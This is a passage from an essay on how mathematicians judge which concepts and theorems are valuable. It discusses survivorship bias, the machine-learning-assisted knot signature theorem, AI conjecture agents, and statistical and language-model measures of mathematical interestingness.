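More evidence came from attempts to extend quadratic reciprocity to cubes and higher powers. Gauss thought that the search for better proofs of the law would lead to new mathematics, and in 1900 Hilbert made proving the most general law of this kind the ninth problem on his list. Emil Artin proved a very broad one in the 1920s, using a function now called the Artin symbol. In the quadratic case, this function reduces to Legendre's symbol. Tappenden concludes that Legendre's symbol was natural from the start, although nobody could have known this from the way Legendre defined it. He argues more generally that the form of a definition alone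 doesn't show whether a concept is artificial.

Artin's result is less surprising than it sounds, because the mathematicians working towards it wanted a law that included the quadratic one. Tappenden admits that anyone can generalise any function and that most such generalisations are uninteresting. He argues that the ones leading to Artin's result are different because they also connected arithmetic with the division of circles, complex analysis and elliptic functions, and because many mathematicians think they explain why the quadratic law holds. Euler had also conjectured the quadratic law from examples decades before Gauss proved it, and an arbitrary classification would not usually support correct predictions about new cases.

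Tappenden finds the same pattern with prime numbers. The school definition concerns a prime's own divisors. A second definition requires that whenever a prime divides a product, it divides at least one of the factors. The two definitions pick out the same primes among ordinary whole numbers greater than 1. But among Kummer's numbers of the form a + b√−5, 2 satisfies the school definition and fails the second, because it divides 6, which equals (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5), but divides neither of those factors. Number theorists adopted the second definition because their most important theorems depend on it.

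### Why success stories can mislead

Survivorship bias is the mistake of judging by the cases that lasted and overlooking the rest. Suppose 200 obscure mathematicians each invented a system and predicted, with as much conviction as Grassmann in his foreword, that later generations would admire it. If four were right, historians would write about those four, and a reader could easily conclude that neglected pioneers tend to be right, although 98 per cent of them were wrong.

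The same bias affects stories about the judgment of famous mathematicians. Tappenden calls Gauss's instinct about reciprocity "astonishingly accurate". But Gauss also said that Fermat's Last Theorem held little interest for him, and work on that problem later helped to produce Wiles's theorem about elliptic curves. To assess his taste, we would have to count both judgments and all the others he made.

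Judging a concept by its later results can also be circular, because a fruitful concept has to lead to significant results, and someone has to judge which results are significant. An enthusiast for triangle geometry could claim that every newly discovered special point vindicated Lemoine. Someone who claims that history has vindicated a moral judgment faces a similar difficulty, because they have to judge that the later events were good.

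Tappenden tries to make the standard firmer by tying significance to explanation. In his view, part of what makes a result significant is that it helps answer a "why" question mathematicians already want answered. This helps because people can often agree that a proof answers a question. But they still have to decide which questions are worth asking, so the standard remains circular, though less directly.

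Finally, attention can make an idea productive. If a famous mathematician happens to choose one of two equally promising problems, that problem may yield more results because of the attention it receives. The judgment that an idea is worth studying then helps produce the evidence for it. Quaternions suggest that this effect has limits. Hamilton was famous and his followers founded an international society to promote quaternions, but Gibbs's vectors still displaced them. However, one case can't show how large the effect usually is.

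### Evidence that is harder to explain away

Vindication is more convincing when the problems were fixed in advance. People had been looking for formulas to solve equations for centuries before Galois, and Leibniz described the algebra he wanted 165 years before Grassmann's book. Galois's and Grassmann's ideas were therefore valuable by a standard that neither man had set. This doesn't completely remove the circularity, since a sceptic may think that the old problems were never worth solving.

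The evidence is also stronger when people with no stake in an idea arrive at it themselves. Adhémar de Saint-Venant in 1845 and Augustin-Louis Cauchy in 1853 published methods that resembled parts of Grassmann's theory. Cauchy's case is weaker evidence, because historians don't know whether he had seen Grassmann's book. The physicist Rudolf Clausius rediscovered Grassmann's law about the forces between electric currents thirty years after Grassmann, and credited him on learning of his work, so advocacy can't explain why Clausius reached the same law.

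Uses outside mathematics are the best reply to the charge of circularity. Whether a QR code scans doesn't depend on what anyone thinks of Galois's work. *Quadratic Reciprocity For Non-Mathematicians* mentions another such use, an encryption scheme that depends on calculations that can only be done efficiently with quadratic reciprocity. However, as Hardy insisted, usefulness differs from the value that mathematicians usually have in mind. Long division has been more useful than most deep theorems. Engineers also choose from the mathematics that already exists, so a subject that received more attention has more chances to be used.

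Each of these replies gives us more reason to think that a particular idea was good, but none deals with survivorship bias. We cannot infer from Grassmann's success how often confident mathematicians are right.

### A fair test

To test judgments of value against later results, researchers would need to collect the judgments before the results came in. They could take 400 new concepts from one year's journals and ask mathematicians which would prove fruitful. Everyone would agree beforehand on what counted as success, such as a role in solving a problem from a fixed list or in proving a theorem in another field. The forecasts would stay sealed for twenty years so that they couldn't influence anyone's choice of research. People who hadn't seen the forecasts would then judge which concepts had succeeded.

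The favoured concepts would also need a comparison group of concepts from the same fields, by authors of similar standing. If 30 of the 100 most favoured concepts succeeded and only 10 of 100 in the comparison group did, the judges would have shown some foresight.

Attention could still explain part of the gap, because the judges' colleagues probably share their tastes and would work on the same concepts anyway. A funding body could reduce this problem by drawing lots among both favoured and unfavoured proposals and funding the winners equally. If the favoured proposals still produced more, extra funding could not be the reason.

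Old reviews would allow a quicker but weaker test. From 1868 a German yearbook, the *Jahrbuch über die Fortschritte der Mathematik*, reviewed new mathematical publications from many countries. Researchers could draw a random sample of its reviews, rate how promising each reviewer found the work, and check what became of the work. The sample would include forgotten papers, which would greatly reduce survivorship bias. But a favourable review might itself have attracted readers and so contributed to the work's success.

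Nobody seems to have published a test of this kind in mathematics. Grassmann recorded his prediction but set no deadline, so it could never have failed. Hilbert's list of 1900 comes closer, because he committed himself publicly to 23 problems before anyone knew what they would lead to. Several, including the ninth, led to a great deal. But he didn't publish a second list of problems he considered less promising, and his fame drew mathematicians to the ones he chose. Some problems he left out might have led to as much with the same publicity.

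## What did machine learning contribute to the 2021 knot theory conjecture?

So far, the judgments of value have all come from people. In 2021, researchers at the AI company DeepMind worked with mathematicians at Oxford and Sydney to find new theorems using machine learning, in which a program learns patterns from examples. *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI* (Davies, Veličković and colleagues, 2021) describes the work in enough detail to separate what the program did from what people decided. One of the two results is about knots.

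### Knots and their invariants

A mathematical knot is a closed loop in three-dimensional space, like a piece of string with its ends glued together. Two loops are the same knot if one can be rearranged into the other without cutting it. Mathematicians tell knots apart using invariants, which are quantities that stay the same however the loop is rearranged.

One invariant is the signature, written σ(K) for a knot K. Mathematicians calculate it from a surface whose edge is the knot, as the edge of a soap film is a loop of wire. A matrix records how loops drawn on this surface wind around one another, and the signature is the number of its positive eigenvalues minus the number of negative ones. In four dimensions, a knot can be the edge of a simpler surface than in three, and the signature limits how simple that surface can be. If the signature is 8 or −8, every such surface has at least four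 handles.

Other invariants come from the space around the knot. For most knots, this space has exactly one natural hyperbolic geometry (a kind of non-Euclidean geometry), so measurements such as its volume depend only on the knot. Cutting open the surface of a tube around the string and laying it flat gives a parallelogram. One side, the meridian, goes once around the string, and the other, the longitude, goes once along its length. Mathematicians draw the parallelogram in the complex plane, with the longitude from 0 to a positive number λ and the meridian from 0 to a complex number μ.

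The signature and the hyperbolic invariants come from very different parts of topology, and nobody knew of a connection between them, though the team suspected there was one.

### From a suspicion to a formula

The researchers start with two kinds of quantity that might be related. They train a neural network, a program with many adjustable numbers, to predict one from the other. If the network does better than chance on examples outside its training data, the two are probably related.

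Davies and colleagues illustrate this with Euler's formula for solids. Suppose a network is trained to predict a solid's number of faces from its number of corners, number of edges, volume and surface area. Analysis of the trained network should show that volume and surface area are irrelevant. A mathematician could then focus on corners and edges and find the formula.

The team calculated invariants for about 1.7 million knots from an existing census and about a million random ones. It then trained a network with three hidden layers of 300 units to predict a knot's signature from about a dozen hyperbolic invariants. On new knots the network was right 78 per cent of the time, compared with a baseline of 25 per cent. Every wrong answer was off by 2, the smallest possible error, because the signature of a knot is always even.

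The team then used attribution, which measures how much each input affects a network's predictions. They calculated how much the network's error changed when an input changed slightly, and averaged this over the data. Three inputs stood out: λ and the real and imaginary parts of μ. A new network with only these inputs was just as accurate.

The network didn't provide a formula. The mathematicians thought about what the three numbers meant geometrically and defined a new quantity, the natural slope:

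slope(K) = Re(λ/μ) = λ × Re(μ)/|μ|²

Here Re means the real part, and |μ| is the length of the meridian. If you set off from the meridian at a right angle and walk straight along the tube until you reach the meridian again, you will have travelled one longitude minus some number of meridians. That number is the slope. If the parallelogram is a rectangle, the slope is 0.

The signature turned out to be roughly half the slope. The knot 12a52, for example, has λ = 27.7228 and μ = −1.2838 + 0.5145i, so its slope is about −18.6. Half of that is −9.3, and the signature is −8. A linear model that used only the slope predicted the signature with 78 per cent accuracy, the same as the original network, so the slope captured everything useful the network had found.

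### The conjecture that failed

The team first conjectured that there are constants c₁ and c₂ such that, for every hyperbolic knot,

|2σ(K) − slope(K)| < c₁ × vol(K) + c₂

where vol(K) is the volume of the space around the knot. Several large datasets supported this. But the team also built about 36,000 knots by joining the ends of braids with repeated patterns of crossings, which they had designed to break the conjecture, and some of them did.

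*The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots* (Davies, Juhász and colleagues, 2021), the companion paper that contains the proofs, explains how such an inequality can fail. If three strands of a suitable knot run in the same direction and are given q full twists, then for large q the slope is about −9q and twice the signature is about −8q. After 1,000 twists the two differ by about 1,000, and the gap keeps growing. The volume stays below a fixed limit, so no choice of constants can make the conjecture true.

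The corrected theorem includes another invariant, the injectivity radius inj(K). A ball that grows around a point in this space eventually runs into itself, and the injectivity radius measures how large it can get at the tightest place outside the tube. The theorem states that for some constant c and every hyperbolic knot,

|2σ(K) − slope(K)| ≤ c × vol(K) × inj(K)⁻³

Adding twists shrinks the injectivity radius towards zero, so the right-hand side grows and the twisted knots are no longer counterexamples. For most knots the radius isn't very small, and the bound is useful. The data show that c must be at least 0.23392, and the team thought it reasonable to conjecture that 0.3 is enough.

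The proof builds a surface that has the knot as its edge and twists around it n times, where n is the even number closest to the slope. A theorem of Cameron Gordon and Richard Litherland gives the signature as n/2 plus a correction that depends on a matrix for the surface. The correction can't be larger than the number of rows in the matrix. The mathematicians showed that they could always choose a surface simple enough to keep that number within the stated bound. They also proved a version that replaces the injectivity radius with corrections for certain very short closed paths.

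The theorem bears on problems that topologists already had. One concerns surgery, which means removing a tube around a knot and gluing it back differently. Each way of regluing it is labelled by a fraction, and only a few produce a space that isn't hyperbolic. For the (−2, 3, 7) pretzel knot, these exceptions lie between 16 and 20, apart from putting the tube back as it was. Minus twice the knot's signature is 16, and minus its slope is about 18.2. The companion paper proves that the exceptions always lie near minus twice the signature, within a margin that depends on the volume and injectivity radius, and suggests that nobody had noticed this before. This is evidence of the theorem's significance that doesn't depend on the publicity about AI.

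### A case with more for the network to do

The other result concerned Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomials, which are important in representation theory, the study of symmetry using matrices. Each pair of permutations, or orderings of a list, has one of these polynomials and a graph. The graph's points are permutations, and its arrows are swaps of two items. A conjecture about forty years old states that the graph determines the polynomial, even if the points aren't labelled with their permutations.

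These graphs can have hundreds of thousands of points, so people find it hard to develop intuition about them. The team trained a network on about 24,000 graphs, and it predicted the polynomials reasonably well. It predicted them much better from a part of the graph that earlier research had suggested. Attribution then showed that swaps involving the first or last item were unexpectedly important. Using this finding, the mathematicians found a way to divide each graph into a hypercube (a cube in any number of dimensions) and the graph of a shorter list. They proved that one such division gives the polynomial by a simple formula.

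Choosing that division relies on the missing labels, so this doesn't settle the old conjecture. If every division of the same kind gave the right polynomial, the labels would be unnecessary. The team checked this for about 3 million graphs of lists with up to seven items, and for more than 130,000 graphs of longer lists, but had not proved it in general when the paper appeared.

### How much did deep learning add?

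In *Deep Learning and Mathematical Intuition* (2021), Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, divided the work on knots into eleven steps and credited machine learning with results in only two: showing that the signature could be predicted and picking out the three relevant inputs. He rejected reports in newspapers and on websites that AI had suggested and even proved theorems, saying it had done neither. He also pointed out that the specialised software that calculated the invariants was probably more sophisticated than the neural network.

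Davis also doubted that the team needed deep learning, which uses networks with several layers. He thought conventional statistics would probably have been enough. Deep learning is most useful for images or text, where thousands of small details matter in complicated ways. The knot problem had about twelve inputs, of which three mattered, and a simple formula connected those three to the signature.

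The companion paper gives some support to this. It reports that the team began with scatter plots of various invariants and found that the strongest and most surprising correlation was between the signature and the real part of μ. But elsewhere it credits machine learning with revealing that relationship. Either way, the pattern was visible in a plot of the right two quantities.

Davis's claim that conventional methods would have worked is plausible but untested, since he didn't try them himself, and it is easier to make in hindsight. Topologists had been calculating these invariants for years without noticing the connection. One widely used table of knots lists the real part of μ without its sign, which would have hidden the fact that the signature usually has the same sign.

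He may also have underestimated how useful attribution was. The corrected theorem includes the injectivity radius, which Davies and colleagues describe as one of the next most important inputs after the original three, so the network may have helped with the correction too. But a topologist who studied the twisted knots would have had reason to consider the injectivity radius anyway.

Later work with a different kind of network supports Davis's point about scale. A Kolmogorov–Arnold network learns a curve for each connection instead of a single number, and people can inspect the curves to see what it has learned. *KAN* (2024) reported that such networks were more accurate on the knot data with far fewer adjustable numbers. According to *Singularity Formation* (2026), about 200 were enough, compared with about 300,000 in a conventional network, and a version with only three inputs reached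 78.2 per cent accuracy. But the researchers already knew which three inputs to look for, so their task was easier than the original discovery.

*KAN* also reports that its networks relied mostly on the real part of μ, whereas the 2021 team had found the imaginary part more important. The formula for the slope includes both, but only the real part determines its sign. The real part also stood out in the 2021 team's scatter plots, so this small disagreement is probably about how attribution ranked the inputs rather than about the mathematics.

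Davis accepted that deep learning had done much more in the work on Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomials. The graphs were enormous, and the importance of swaps at the ends of the list had surprised the mathematicians. But he noted that people had still used deep knowledge of the problem to design the network and choose which parts of the graph to try.

His last objection was to the phrase "guiding human intuition", because intuition in mathematics means a sense of why something is true, and a report that three inputs predict a fourth quantity 78 per cent of the time doesn't provide one. *Is deep learning a useful tool for the pure mathematician?* (2023) uses the word more broadly, arguing that deep learning is most useful for the intuitive parts of mathematics, such as spotting patterns and deciding where counterexamples might lie. The two views are compatible, because a tool can help someone decide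 where to look without helping them understand what they find.

### Who decided what mattered

The record of the knot project makes it possible to assign each decision to a person or a machine.

| Decision | Who made it | What the computer supplied |
|---|---|---|
| To look for a link between the two kinds of invariant | The team | Nothing |
| Which invariants to study | The team | Their values, and early scatter plots |
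| Which inputs best predict the signature | The network, with attribution | The ranking of the inputs |
| That the pattern deserved study | The team | An accuracy of 78 per cent |
| Which formula to use | The team | Three relevant inputs |
| Where to look for counterexamples | The team | Invariants of about 36,000 knots |
| Which corrected inequality to prove | The team | A further relevant input |

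Only one of these decisions came from the network, and it wasn't a judgment of value. Attribution shows which inputs are useful for prediction, whether or not the relation is interesting. The early scatter plots also showed correlations among the hyperbolic invariants, but the team found these predictable and didn't pursue them. The link with the signature could surprise only someone who knew that the two subjects had seemed unrelated.

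The team chose the signature partly for practical reasons. Several other invariants from four-dimensional topology were strongly correlated with it, but the signature was more classical and easier to calculate. It is also a whole number, which makes prediction simpler.

Davies and colleagues wrote that the mathematician can steer towards conjectures that "seem interesting, plausibly true and, ideally, suggestive of a proof strategy". They never claimed that the network had made these choices, and they contrasted their approach with using machine learning to generate conjectures directly.

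### An agent that proposes its own conjectures

More recent systems do generate conjectures directly. In *Moonshine*, Chen and Jiang (2026) describe an AI agent whose main purpose is to propose valuable conjectures and then try to prove or refute them. It uses large language models, keeps a record of failed attempts and works for long periods without human direction.

The example starts from the Jacobian conjecture, a problem from 1939 about functions built from polynomials. The Jacobian determinant of a function measures how it stretches or flips space near each point. If the determinant isn't zero at a point, inputs close to that point all have different outputs, but distant inputs may still share an output. Similarly, a runner on a circular track is never in the same place twice within a few seconds, but returns to the start after a lap. The Jacobian conjecture implied that no two inputs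 share an output when the function is built from complex polynomials and its determinant is a nonzero constant.

Moonshine transferred the question to a simple kind of neural network with n inputs, N hidden units and n outputs:

F(x) = Aσ(Bx + c)

A and B are matrices, c is a list of numbers, and σ here is an S-shaped function that the network applies to each hidden unit, not a signature. Moonshine's Neural Jacobian Conjecture states that if the determinant of F is positive everywhere, no two inputs have the same output.

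The conjecture is easy to prove when N = n, because F is then a chain of reversible steps. Moonshine also found proofs for N = n + 1, one with the language model GPT-5.5-pro and another with DeepSeek-V4-pro. If two different inputs had the same output, the values of their hidden units could differ only along one fixed line. A certain quantity would then have to be the same at both ends of a segment of this line, but the condition on the determinant forces it to either rise or fall along the whole segment. With two or more extra hidden units, the differences are no longer confined to a single line, and the conjecture remains open.

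The proofs are weak evidence for the whole conjecture, though Chen and Jiang treat them as preliminary evidence for it. The argument depends on there being only one line, but most networks have many more hidden units than inputs. Within any bounded region, a wide enough network can closely approximate almost any smooth function, including one that wraps around like the running track. So if the conjecture is true for wide networks, it must be because the determinant can't stay positive both inside and outside that region.

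It is also unclear who or what judged the conjecture worth stating. Chen and Jiang don't explain how Moonshine chose it over other possible analogies, and they themselves are the ones who call it meaningful. They have a stake in the answer, since they list a company called Moonshine Technology among their affiliations. Gangloff (2026), in *What makes a theorem interesting?*, observes that most systems of this kind rely on a single measure, such as how long a proof is compared with its statement, or on a language model's judgment. Chen and Jiang also write that the conjecture will have been useful even if it turns out to be false. That may be true, but it means that proving or disproving the conjecture wouldn't test whether it was useful.

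Chen and Jiang gave the parallel with the original Jacobian conjecture as one reason for interest in their neural version. The parallel was already imperfect, because in 1994 Sergey Pinchuk had found a real polynomial function whose Jacobian determinant is positive everywhere but which sends different inputs to the same output. Then in July 2026, about a month after the Moonshine paper, Levent Alpöge refuted the original conjecture in three dimensions. *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (Gao, 2026) extended the refutation to every higher dimension. A proof of the neural version would now show a contrast between networks and polynomials, which might make it more interesting, but it would still need a use. The knot theorem immediately helped with questions about surgery and four-dimensional surfaces, whereas Chen and Jiang name no existing problem that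 their conjecture would help to solve.

Alpöge's result also led to a project in which AI models did far more of the mathematics than the network had done for knots, though a person still chose the question. The Gaussian Moments Conjecture, a statement about averages of polynomials, would have implied the Jacobian conjecture, so it had to be false too. *Small Counterexamples to the Gaussian Moments Conjecture* (2026) reports that its human author asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Pro whether a small counterexample might exist. The model produced a four-variable counterexample without further help, and Claude Fable 5 then found a three-variable one.

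*Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (2026), a Google DeepMind paper, suggests rating a result's significance separately from how much AI contributed to it, and leaves the details to mathematicians. The knot theorem would score well for significance and modestly for AI's contribution. Moonshine's conjecture would score highly for AI's contribution, but its significance will depend on whether mathematicians outside the project find a reason to care about it.

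## Can a machine learn which theorems mathematicians find interesting?

An AI agent that proposes its own conjectures, such as Moonshine, can produce far more than anyone will read, so it needs a way to decide which to keep. Researchers in automated mathematics call the quality it should look for interestingness. Some have written formulas for it, and others have trained statistical models on mathematicians' choices.

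### Criteria written by hand

In the 1970s Douglas Lenat's program AM (Automated Mathematician) explored elementary set theory and number theory using 243 hand-written rules of thumb. According to Gangloff, some of these rated a concept by how many examples it had, or by its links to concepts that already had high ratings, and the program rediscovered prime numbers in this way. Graffiti, a 1980s program that made conjectures about graphs, kept a conjecture only if earlier ones did not imply it.

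HR, a program from 2000 by Simon Colton, Alan Bundy and Toby Walsh, scored concepts with several simple formulas. Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues rebuilt five of them in *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (2025). One is applicability, the share of known cases that fit a concept. Eight of the numbers from 1 to 20 are prime, so "prime" scores 0.4 on that range. "Equal to itself" scores 1, because every number is equal to itself. Another, comprehensibility, is 1 divided by the number of steps needed to construct the concept. A concept that takes ten steps scores 0.1, even if much of mathematics depends on it.

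### Evolving a formula

Tsoukalas and colleagues wanted a program to find a better formula by itself. In FERMAT, the environment they built, an agent starts with a few notions, such as zero, addition and divisibility, and combines them into new definitions and conjectures. The agent uses a short scoring program to choose which concepts to develop. A language model writes many scoring programs, and the agent uses each one in several one-minute explorations. The system keeps the programs that lead the agent to the most items on a list of 180 definitions, conjectures and theorems from a number theory textbook, and the language model then writes variations on those programs.

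An agent that chose at random found 4.4 of the items on average. An agent guided by comprehensibility, the best of HR's formulas, found 8.6, and the best evolved programs raised the average to about 24, only 13 per cent of the list. The evolved programs also tended to score equality too highly. Equality is useful at the start, but the agent went on to fill its theory with redundant or empty statements about it.

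People chose the 180 items, so Gangloff isn't quite right to describe such measures as learned independently of what humans select. The choice of target also limits what the measure can learn. The experiment rewarded the agent only for rediscovering textbook concepts on the list, so it couldn't show whether the agent would recognise a good new idea.

### Compression

A more ambitious proposal is that mathematics is interesting when it compresses well. Gangloff summarises *Machine learning and information theory concepts towards an AI Mathematician* (2024), by Yoshua Bengio and Nikolay Malkin, as equating valuable mathematics with short descriptions that lie close to many provable statements.

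In *Compression is all you need*, Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues (2026) compare definitions and theorems to abbreviations. Recording the number 999,999 with tally strokes takes 999,999 strokes, but with added symbols for ten, a hundred and so on up to a hundred thousand, it takes 54 symbols, nine of each kind. This works because the order of the strokes doesn't matter. If order matters, there are so many possible strings that even a large stock of abbreviations can't shorten them all by more than a fixed factor.

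Aksenov and colleagues found that Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean, is highly compressible, although one might expect formal proofs to resist compression because the order of their symbols matters. They compared the length of each entry as written with its length after repeatedly replacing every definition and earlier result with its contents, until only basic symbols were left. The written length stayed about the same however many layers of definitions an entry rested on, while the expanded length roughly doubled with each layer. The longest entry expands to about 10¹⁰⁴ symbols. They conclude that the mathematics people value is a small, highly compressible part of all the mathematics that follows from the axioms.

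They suggest two measures of interest based on this. Deductive compression is high when a short statement has a very long proof, and reductive compression is high when definitions greatly shorten an entry. A refinement similar to Google's PageRank raises the score of results that support other valuable results.

Even if their conclusion is correct, it doesn't give an agent a way to choose which theorems to keep. Mathlib consists mostly of minor lemmas, which are also in the compressible region. The draughts theorem also scores high on deductive compression, because its statement is one line and its proof is a vast search. Compressibility also depends partly on how a proof is written. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) reports that AI-written proofs have two to four times as much compression available as Mathlib's, and that their layout realises a smaller share of it. Automated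 tactics account for some of the difference, but one set of AI-written proofs that used none still had 1.5 times as much available compression as Mathlib's. A measure that rewarded available compression would favour a repetitive proof over a tidy proof of the same theorem.

### Length and difficulty

A simpler measure divides the length of a theorem's proof by the length of its statement. Fermat's Last Theorem scores very high because its statement fits on one line and its proof took hundreds of pages. But the draughts theorem also scores very high, while Euclid's theorem scores low because its proof takes only a few lines. Gangloff adds that a reformulation with no new facts may still be valuable because it shortens many other proofs.

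Some agents look instead for problems that they can only just solve. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026), by Maissam Barkeshli, Michael Douglas and Michael Freedman, describes this approach. It suits an agent that learns from its own successes, but it is a poor guide to what mathematicians value. Gangloff gave a theorem-proving model 32 attempts at each of about 8,500 theorems from Mathlib. The model solved 8 per cent of the theorems that mathematicians had singled out and 38 per cent of randomly chosen ones. The gap was much smaller for ordinary theorems with statements of about the same length as the singled-out ones, of which the model solved 17.5 per cent. Difficulty also added almost nothing to what the size of the proof already showed about which theorems had been singled out.

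### Language models as judges

Many recent systems ask a language model whether a result is interesting. In *A Matter of Interest*, Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025) compared such judgments with people's. They recruited 63 people with some college mathematics through Prolific, a website for paid studies. They used 18 problems, mostly taken or adapted from American school competitions. Each person thought about ten of the problems for at least a minute each, then rated how interesting and how difficult each was from 0 to 100. Twelve language models, including GPT-5 and o3, rated the same problems 20 times each.

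The researchers averaged the ratings for each problem and calculated R², the squared correlation between the human and model averages. It ranged from about 0.48 to 0.78, depending on the model. When they split the people randomly into two halves, the averages from each half had an R² of 0.72 with each other. But half the participants give a noisier average than all of them, and with so few problems the 0.72 could plausibly have been anywhere from 0.53 to 0.87, so these results don't show that the best models predicted people's tastes better than other people did.

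Averages can also match when the ratings behind them are very different. Suppose half the people rate a problem 30 and half rate it 70, while a model always rates it 50. The averages are the same, but every human rating differs from the model's by 20 points. Mishra and colleagues measured this kind of difference with the Wasserstein distance, the average number of points the ratings in one set would have to move to match the other. Two halves of the human group were 9.5 points apart. The small model Mistral 7B was 12.4 points from the people, while GPT-5 was 21.2 and o3 was 21.9. Pooling the answers of o3 and three Mistral models reduced the distance to 9.1. So a newer, more capable model isn't necessarily a better substitute for a group of people, and an agent that relies on one judge will miss much of the variety in human taste.

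The models also tended to give nearly the same ratings for interest and difficulty. The R² between the two ratings averaged 0.47 for individual people but was 0.9 or more for every reasoning model (a model that works through a problem at length before answering). In a separate survey, 48 competitors at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad rated how important various reasons, such as a simple and elegant statement, were in making a problem interesting. Their answers covered the whole scale, whereas most models gave the same one or two answers even over 50 attempts.

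Participants did not have to be research mathematicians, and competition problems are chosen to be solvable in a short time. Someone might enjoy such a problem without thinking its answer matters to anyone else. The study is therefore better evidence about what makes a good puzzle than about what makes a theorem worth keeping.

### What mathematicians single out

Gangloff's preprint of 3 November 2026 covers 237,115 theorems in Mathlib and uses three signs that mathematicians had already considered a theorem important. Contributors often list a file's main results at the top, and 3,205 theorems appear in such lists. Some theorems appear in one of four curated lists, such as a list of 100 famous theorems. Some have names, such as Fermat's little theorem. These groups barely overlap. For any two of them, between 3 and 10 per cent of the theorems in at least one group are in both.

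For each theorem, Gangloff calculated 15 features that are available as soon as the theorem is proved. Some describe the statement, including its length, its hypotheses, how improbable its wording is under a language model and how much it differs from earlier results. Others describe the proof, including its length relative to the statement and how evenly it draws on different subfields. Another feature, dependency height, is the length of the longest chain of earlier results leading to the theorem. A statistical model then weighted the features, and the theorems in a subfield were ranked by their weighted totals.

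The study measures success by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a singled-out theorem ranks above one that nobody singled out. Suppose two main results score 9 and 5, and three ordinary theorems score 7, 3 and 2. Pairing each main result with each ordinary theorem gives six pairs. The main result scores higher in every pair except 5 and 7, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scores would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

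| Ranking method | Main results | Curated lists | Named theorems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of proof relative to statement | 0.685 | 0.666 | 0.693 |
| Dependency height | 0.725 | 0.715 | 0.708 |
| How much later results use the theorem | 0.581 | 0.630 | 0.634 |
| All 15 features | 0.783 | 0.833 | 0.830 |
| Language model, statement only | 0.759 | 0.814 | 0.767 |
| Features and language model | 0.813 | 0.871 | 0.844 |

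No single feature did as well as the combination, which is a problem for any agent that relies on compression or proof length alone. The language model rated each theorem from 0 to 9 without seeing its name. When Gangloff also showed it the proofs, the model did about as well as the features on main results and named theorems, and better on curated lists. Gangloff attributes its advantage on the lists to its familiarity with the results that courses and surveys treat as landmarks.

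Once the features were known, a theorem's later use did not improve predictions of whether mathematicians would find it interesting. This is surprising if fruitfulness is part of a theorem's value, but use inside Mathlib mostly reflects technical convenience. A lemma about rearranging brackets may appear in thousands of proofs even if no mathematician finds it interesting.

These scores are good enough to help sort a library but not to pick out its best theorems. Only about 1.4 per cent of the theorems are main results. With an AUROC of 0.783, more than 2,000 ordinary theorems would rank above the average main result in a subfield of 10,000 theorems.

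### How much of the taste is shared

The people who list main results, curate lists and name theorems might care about different things. To find out, Gangloff fitted one set of weights to all three groups together and compared it with weights fitted to each group separately. Since random scores already give an AUROC of 0.5, the comparison counts only what lies above that:

share kept = (AUROC with shared weights − 0.5) / (AUROC with the group's own weights − 0.5)

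For main results, the shared weights give a score of 0.758 and the group's own weights give 0.783. The shared weights therefore achieve 91 per cent of the group's own margin above 0.5 (0.258/0.283). The figure is 99 per cent for curated lists (0.329/0.333) and 98 per cent for named theorems (0.322/0.330).

These figures somewhat overstate how well the shared weights work, because Gangloff fitted the weights partly to the same group that each figure tests them on. A stricter test fits the weights to one group and uses them to rank another. Weights fitted to named theorems rank main results with an AUROC of 0.706, which by the same formula keeps only 73 per cent of the signal. The other pairings keep between 83 and 95 per cent. The three groups still have a lot in common, though less than the earlier figures suggest.

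A theorem scores higher under the shared weights if its proof is long compared with its statement, rests on a deep chain of earlier results and draws on several subfields. These features resemble some accounts of depth that philosophers have proposed, although the statistical model was not given those accounts. Novelty and explicit hypotheses also raise the score, while wording to which a general language model assigns low probability lowers it.

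Giving each subfield its own weights did not improve Gangloff's rankings and in most cases made them slightly worse, although Gowers's contrast between theory-builders and problem-solvers might suggest that algebra and combinatorics need different weights. This result is weaker evidence of a common taste than it seems, because each subfield provides fewer examples, which makes its weights less accurate, and the features may not capture what combinatorialists value in an argument. Individual authors did differ in taste, but the effect on the rankings was small. Gangloff took 500 prolific authors, noted which results they chose to state in their introductions, and estimated each author's taste separately from each half of their papers. The two estimates correlated at 0.15 to 0.27, compared with 0.04 to 0.05 for random sets of papers in the same field.

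Gangloff also tried the shared weights from Mathlib on the libraries of two other proof assistants, Metamath and HOL Light, which have different logics and communities. With only five features that all three libraries have in common, the Mathlib weights ranked the theorems on Metamath's own list of 100 with an AUROC of 0.769, almost as good as the 0.778 from weights fitted to Metamath. For HOL Light's theorems named after people, they did better than HOL Light's own weights (0.749 against 0.715). However, they ranked Metamath's other named results worse than chance, at 0.416. Most of these are elementary rules such as the commutative law, which have names because people constantly need to refer to them, and their proofs are neither long nor deep.

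This transfer shows that the weights reflect more than Mathlib's documentation habits. It can't show that they reflect anything independent of mathematicians, because all three communities learned much the same mathematics and several of the lists contain the same famous theorems.

### Predicting later choices

A ranking might succeed only because a theorem's fame has already affected how people write about it, so Gangloff tested whether models could predict curators' later choices. Models trained on Mathlib's curated lists at four past dates ranked theorems added afterwards with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.85, and the language model reached 0.85 to 0.89. But the additions that the language model ranked highest included Roth's theorem on arithmetic progressions, which dates from 1952. A model could do well on this test by predicting that curators will eventually add theorems that are already famous,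 which wouldn't show that it can predict which new theorems will become famous.

Research papers are a harder test. Gangloff tried to predict which results in papers from 2010 to 2018 would be cited by number in later papers. The features reached an AUROC of 0.569, the language model 0.591 and both together 0.601. Two facts about a result predicted citation better, with an AUROC of 0.625: whether it was in the introduction, and whether its author had called it a theorem, proposition or lemma. Adding the features and the language model raised this by 0.025. Part of the difficulty is that papers written in prose leave most of their dependencies implicit, so the features that worked best in Mathlib are missing or incomplete.

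Memorization doesn't seem to explain the methods' performance. On 1,418 papers that appeared after the language models were released, both methods were better at identifying the results in the introduction than on the older papers. Gangloff thinks this is because the files for the newer papers were more complete.

### Definitions and close variants

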